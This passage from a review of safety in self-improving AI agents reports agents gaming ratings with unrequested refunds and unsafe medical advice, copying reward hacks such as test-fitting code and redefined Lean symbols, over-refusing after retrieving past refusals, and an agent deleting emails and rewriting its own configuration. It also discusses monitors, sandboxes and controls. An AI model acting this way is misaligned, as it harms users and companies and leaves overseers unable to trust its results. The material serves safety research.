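The extra instructions had almost no effect, so the content of the memories was responsible. The team read cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that most of the memories described how to carry out a task. A memory of how to light something, for instance, is harmless in one household task and dangerous in another. But some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in skill, as with SEAgent. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish tasks it had previously failed.

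Memories can also preserve refusals. When GPT-4o stored records of harmful tasks it had refused, unsafe behavior increased much less. But the agent also began refusing some harmless tasks, and so completed fewer of them, because its memory system sometimes retrieved past refusals in situations that didn't call for them.

### Shortcuts learned from customer ratings

Stored feedback can teach an agent to pursue high ratings at the expense of its job. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a customer asked a service agent, "What is your exchange policy?" The agent's memory showed that its past refunds had an average rating of 98 out of 100, while its explanations of policy averaged 15. It also included a record of a customer who asked about returns, received a refund without requesting one, and gave a rating of 99. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to the new customer by refunding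 their latest order in full.

The instructions defined success as a rating of at least 90, so a refund was the best choice by that standard. The ratings did not include the cost to the company, just as Absolute Zero's rewards include no penalty for a lost refusal.

Shao and colleagues designed 40 such cases, ten each in sales, service, medicine and finance, and tried them on seven leading models. They report that the models followed the harmful shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases. No model did so without the memories. Rates varied widely between models. In one run that people also checked, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini recommended rest and steady breathing, because earlier patients had given low ratings after being sent to the emergency room. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with the same injury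 to go to the emergency room immediately and pointed out that the low ratings seemed to come from people without real emergencies.

The researchers wrote these memories to make the harmful action look successful almost every time. The results show how readily a model follows such a record, but not how often real customers would produce one, so they also ran a simulation in which an agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations. The agent's behavior on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly worsened. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

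This suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough, but it is one simulated run. It is also unclear how the refund earned its rating, because the published instructions for the simulated customer who gives the ratings describe the sale of a drone and call for a high score only if the seller lies.

### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of loss of safety behaviour. For the smaller general model trained with Absolute Zero, they used DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach safety. For agents with memories, they added an instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently.

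The researchers also tested AFlow, which automatically redesigns the sequence of steps an agent follows. Its best design for coding had the agent write three solutions and choose among them. When the request was for malware, the agent could choose the most complete, and therefore most harmful, version. To counter this, the researchers added a reminder at the selection step to avoid unsafe solutions. The table compares the results.

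| System and measure | Before | After self-improvement | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| SE-Agent, refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Agents with stored ratings, safe decisions | 100% | 28.2% | 48.6% | 28% |
| AFlow, refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The first remedy looks the most effective, but the original loss was small and the recovery was only 13 answers out of 400. It also relies on outside safety data, which makes the system less autonomous. The memory instruction did not reduce SE-Agent's success on software problems, but most of the damage remained. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that fixed instructions were not enough for agents whose memories contained misleading records and biased feedback.

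A more direct remedy is to restore the missing safety signal during training. Liu and colleagues did this by adding a reward model that penalized unsafe answers. It slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the improvement in reasoning, so the safety reward now conflicted with the task reward.

Their alternative was to protect the parts of the model involved in refusing. They used a tool called a transcoder to break the model's internal activity into many separate features, and selected those that contributed most to refusals on 1,429 harmful prompts. These made up less than 2 percent of all features. Switching them off in the Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2 to 48.7 percent, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. If $S$ is the selected set and $\theta_0$ are the original weights, training then maximizes

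$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{i \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_i(\theta_0)\,\|\,f_i(\theta)\big).$$

The second term grows as the activity $f_i$ of each selected feature moves away from its original pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. All other features can change freely.

With this penalty, refusals stayed above 95 percent and reasoning improved about as much as without any protection. The result held in runs of up to 5,000 steps. But a large penalty made the models refuse more harmless requests, and Liu and colleagues report only that such refusals stayed below 18 percent at their chosen setting. They give that setting as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, which makes the trade-off hard to judge. The method protects only the refusals a model has already learned, so it would probably do little for a service agent that gives away refunds, since no refusal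 is involved.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often learn from each other's work as well as their own. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways in which self-improving agents can abandon their earlier training. An agent may find that breaking a rule is repeatedly rewarded, or it may copy other agents that break it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied copying in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could cheat by returning that wrong answer for the test's input, but the instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. In most experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

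When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment showed that most of the gap came from one sentence telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

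Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The explicit rule had not changed, but the acceptance label now conflicted with it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats copied the approach, so the label cannot fully explain the copying. The record also showed agents how to pass a test that no correct program could pass.

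Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when it was marked as accepted. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The 70 percent rate fell to 39 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled as accepted, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

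Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and did not train any of the models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen cheating in agents built on four open models, and found that even small ones could get stronger closed models to cheat. Vaid reports that in these tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Resistance to copying may therefore depend on the model version and the setting, not just on the company that trained the model.

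The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in a group of 100 Google DeepMind research agents. The agents were writing proofs in Lean, and one discovered that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by changing the meaning of its symbols. The conjecture's text stayed the same, so the checker accepted the proof. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the trick. The group soon had accepted "proofs" of all 34 remaining problems. Lean is one of the most reliable sources of grounded rewards, but the rules around it in this case did not stop agents from redefining symbols.

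Incidents like this do not show how much of the cheating comes from copying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another case, in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees.

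Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. It remains untested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying, or whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

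## Proposals for supervising open-ended systems

Vaid's recommendations would protect one kind of reward. Other researchers have asked how to supervise a whole open-ended system, one that keeps inventing new things with no fixed end point. Few have tested their safeguards directly, but the earlier cases provide evidence on several of these safeguards.

### Control and creativity

People build open-ended systems to get results they could not have specified, so they can't list every acceptable result or test for every dangerous one in advance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control.

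In their account, designers can lose control at two points. The designer has an ideal objective, such as useful and harmless intelligence, but the search runs on explicit incentives, which are only a guess at what will achieve it. Agents that can learn then develop incentives of their own. For example, evolution favors only survival and reproduction, but it produced human intelligence, which people used to invent birth control.

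Ecoffet and colleagues think it can be good for an agent to depart from its original incentives, since love and justice would not survive if people cared only about reproducing. This complicates the usual aim of making an agent's goals match its designer's. The ability to depart is also not very reassuring, because an agent could use it to abandon good incentives as well as bad ones.

They compare two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which probably slows progress. The comparison does not settle how much control is best, and evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the pest they were supposed to control.

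Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. Researchers could copy a system partway through a run, continue each copy with different random choices, and measure how far the results diverge. If the copies ended up in similar places, researchers could learn something about the rest by testing a few. In another test, a system would have to find good solutions in one list of categories without ever finding any in a forbidden list. Such tests take few resources in simulation, but their results may not predict how a larger system behaves.

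### Why one round of testing is not enough

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that an AI system can't go far beyond human knowledge unless it creates, tests and corrects knowledge of its own, as scientists do. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a fixed dataset that teaches this in advance. This argument supports continued experimentation more strongly than autonomy, because people could still choose or approve the experiments.

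Their definition of open-endedness also helps explain the safety problem. An observer studies everything the system has made up to time $t$ and predicts what it will make at a later time $T$. If $\ell(t,T)$ is the prediction error, the system is open-ended for that observer when two conditions hold:

$$\text{Novelty: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

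$$\text{Learnability: } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \text{ whenever } t<t'<T$$

Suppose an observer's prediction error equals the number of months between the last observation and the month being predicted. This satisfies both conditions for open-endedness. An observer who stops watching after month 1 has an error of 9 for month 10, while one who watches until month 9 has an error of 1. A single safety test before release therefore becomes less informative over time, and repeated testing limits the decline. A screen of random noise is not open-ended, because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the odds.

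Hughes and colleagues base part of their safety account on learnability. If people can no longer understand what a system makes, they can't supervise it, and under their definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. They therefore treat human understanding as a minimum requirement. But a system can keep running after it stops meeting the definition, and people can understand a new poison without being any safer. Hughes and colleagues also want systems to bring unexpected and important results to people's attention. They acknowledge that steering a system toward a goal while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

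### Seven risks and ten safeguards

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of risks in *Position*, an updated version of their 2025 paper *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They name seven: unpredictable results, guidance that goes out of date, values that drift, results that nobody can trace or reproduce, wasted computation, harm to society, and a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty.

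Some of their examples involve OpenClaw, a popular software agent. In one reported incident, it lost an instruction to ask before acting when it condensed its working memory, and it began deleting a user's emails. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. OpenClaw is not fully open-ended, so these incidents illustrate how such failures happen but not how common they would be in fully open-ended systems.

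The claimed trade-off is the least convincing of the seven. Sheth and colleagues say that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third. They point out that OpenClaw's skill library grew to more than 5,400 skills while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that rapid growth and poor security can coincide, but not that one requires the other. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a four-line warning greatly reduced the copying of harmful code, and agents still completed about as many tasks.

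Sheth and colleagues present their safeguards as research directions and did not test them. The table compares each safeguard with the closest evidence, most of which comes from narrower systems.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review or filter results | Problems no automatic check anticipates | Reviewers' time | Bailey and colleagues found flaws in invented theorems by reading them |
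| Readable reasoning and analysis of the model's internal activity | Dangerous changes before they affect results | Expert work; explanations can mislead | Liu, Fu and Ho found and protected features involved in refusals |
| Cheap monitors that escalate suspicious cases | Familiar problems in large volumes of output | False alarms and missed cases | A code scanner worked until attackers made a small change |
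| Overseers that learn alongside the system | New kinds of problem | The overseer can drift too | Training the judge helped J-Zero but amplified errors in Zhu and colleagues' tests |
| Simulated consequences and limits on real actions | Irreversible harm | Less useful work; inaccurate simulations | Developers use sandboxes, but their benefit is hard to measure |
| Exploration only near known safe behavior | Sudden moves into dangerous territory | Missed discoveries | Related methods exist for ordinary reinforcement learning |
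| A budget for complexity or change | Results that outpace reviewers | Slower progress | No direct test |
| Fixed rules | Known forbidden actions | Little, but rules miss the unforeseen | Wu and colleagues' warning worked; Vaid's agents often broke an explicit rule |
| Safety training that continues as the system changes | Gradual loss of safe behavior | Slower improvement at tasks | A safety reward slowed the loss of refusals but reduced reasoning gains |
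| Changing tests and simulated attacks on the whole process | Failures that take several rounds to develop | Repeated testing | Lin and colleagues exposed backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss |

A budget for change limits how much a system can change in each round, but not how far it can move over many rounds. A system that may move one unit per round can be 100 units from its starting point after 100 rounds. Safety declined gradually in the Absolute Zero runs, and a limit on each step might have allowed the same loss. Keeping the system near known safe behavior would prevent this, but it would also rule out discoveries that require moving far from that behavior.

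Sheth and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They reply that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of safety. The second is that open-ended search can help find weaknesses in other models. They agree, but say it still needs its own safety analysis. The third is that safeguards may be ineffective or too restrictive. Several rows of the table support this objection, which is a reason to combine safeguards and limit what a system can damage when they fail.

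### Making human review affordable

Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to write a check for, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that it can be too expensive for a large search. They suggest studying which kinds of human input have the most effect, and training models of human preferences to guide the rest of the search.

Monitors reduce the work of human review only if they miss few harmful cases. Suppose agents write 1,000 skills, ten of them harmful. At the rates Wu and colleagues measured for a code scanner, people would read about 190 harmless skills and see eight or nine of the harmful ones. After the attackers' small change, people would read just as many harmless skills but probably see at most one harmful one.

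AI reviewers have weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which 12 leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. In another study, an automated review of manuscripts alone rated the best AI agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. Human reviews and reviews that also examined the underlying work showed that this rating was too generous. Reviewers of open-ended systems therefore need access to the work itself as well as the system's account of it.

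Chen and colleagues distinguish people who review every change from those who only audit results and decide what to deploy. Nearly all the systems in their survey fit the second arrangement, which takes less effort. Restricting what the system can change also saves effort. One financial trading agent, SHARP, can revise only a structured set of written rules, so people can compare versions and restore an old one. This makes review easier but prevents any improvement that the rules cannot express.

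### Safeguards in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts several of these ideas into practice with a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent tests each change, whereas the original Gödel machine, a theoretical system Schmidhuber proposed, changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

The agent consists of Python code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

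Over 80 rounds, the success rate on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software tasks, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The run took about two weeks and used language models that are now outdated.

Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with time limits and restricted network access. A sandbox limits the damage from bad code but doesn't detect bad code, and it also prevents the agent from doing useful work outside. The researchers monitored scores and code changes as well, and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. However, their comparison runs removed self-modification or the archive and kept the safeguards, so the experiment can't show what the safeguards prevented. They also reported a case in which an agent raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the underlying problem.

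The archive records each agent's parent and the changes to its code. If reviewers find a dangerous change, they can identify every descendant that may have inherited it and return to an earlier version. In the SWE-bench run, agent 24 led to many later improvements, so a hidden flaw in it could have spread widely. The record is easy to keep, and the archive also improved performance. A version of the system that always built on the latest working agent did worse. But the record helps only if someone notices the problem and can understand the code.

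The run is also slight evidence for the tension that Ecoffet and colleagues describe. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a reviewer who rejected every decline would have ended the lineage that produced it. However, this evidence concerns performance, and rejecting unsafe changes might hinder progress less.

Newer systems keep fewer parts fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that later systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. Reviewing such an agent only between tasks would not stop it from using a harmful change during a task.

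Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the controls run entirely outside the agent's program, because anything that influences the agent could otherwise reach them. This should stop an agent from switching off its controls. But a fixed evaluator may become outdated when the agent improves, as the frozen judges did.

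### What self-play developers should report

Outsiders will struggle to assess even a well-designed safeguard if developers publish only final scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*. They argue that self-play still depends on someone's choice of what counts as good training material. That choice is built into the "anchor", which turns the system's output into feedback and may be an interpreter, a known answer or a majority vote.

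They recommend that developers of self-play systems report the anchor, the rule for selecting tasks, the verifier, the policy for reusing old material, and the known failures. For R-Zero, the selection rule would be its filter for split votes, and the known failures would include the falling accuracy of its labels. The anchor and the verifier would both be the solver's majority vote, so readers could see that nothing outside the model checked the labels.

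Li and colleagues also recommend reporting a task's difficulty as a dated estimate for a particular model, with the number of attempts and the sampling settings. The same problem may be impossible for one model, useful for another and too easy for a third. If the verifier learns during training, developers should record its versions too.

These reports would cost little compared with training, but they can include only failures that developers know about and choose to disclose. They could also help attackers, since the attacker in Lin and colleagues' tests knew which self-improvement system the victim used. Li and colleagues did not test whether reporting prevents failures. Its clearest benefit would be making results easier to compare, since differences in settings currently make it hard to tell whether R-Zero or G-Zero works better.

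### Checking the goal as well as the score

Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that managed several weeks of additional training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. During the run, its internal scores reached record highs while its external results did not improve. The system detected this mismatch and began to treat high internal scores as evidence against a candidate.

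This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the system had an outside score for comparison. If both scores had shared the same flaw, comparing them would have shown no discrepancy. Another experiment in the survey had models criticize their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in their revisions fell by 55 percent, and a single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. Nobody has established how much outside information a system needs to keep improving.

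Accurate scores also can't show whether a goal is still worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues propose a benchmark with deliberately outdated or mistaken goals. It would test whether a system notices the problem, not how well it pursues the goal. They say researchers could build it today, but no one has.

They found an even larger gap in methods for outside verification. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern theory, limits or safety, and almost none explain how to prove to an outsider what a training process is improving. Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Without verification methods, an auditor could inspect a developer's sandbox and records but could not confirm that self-improvement had stayed below an agreed limit.
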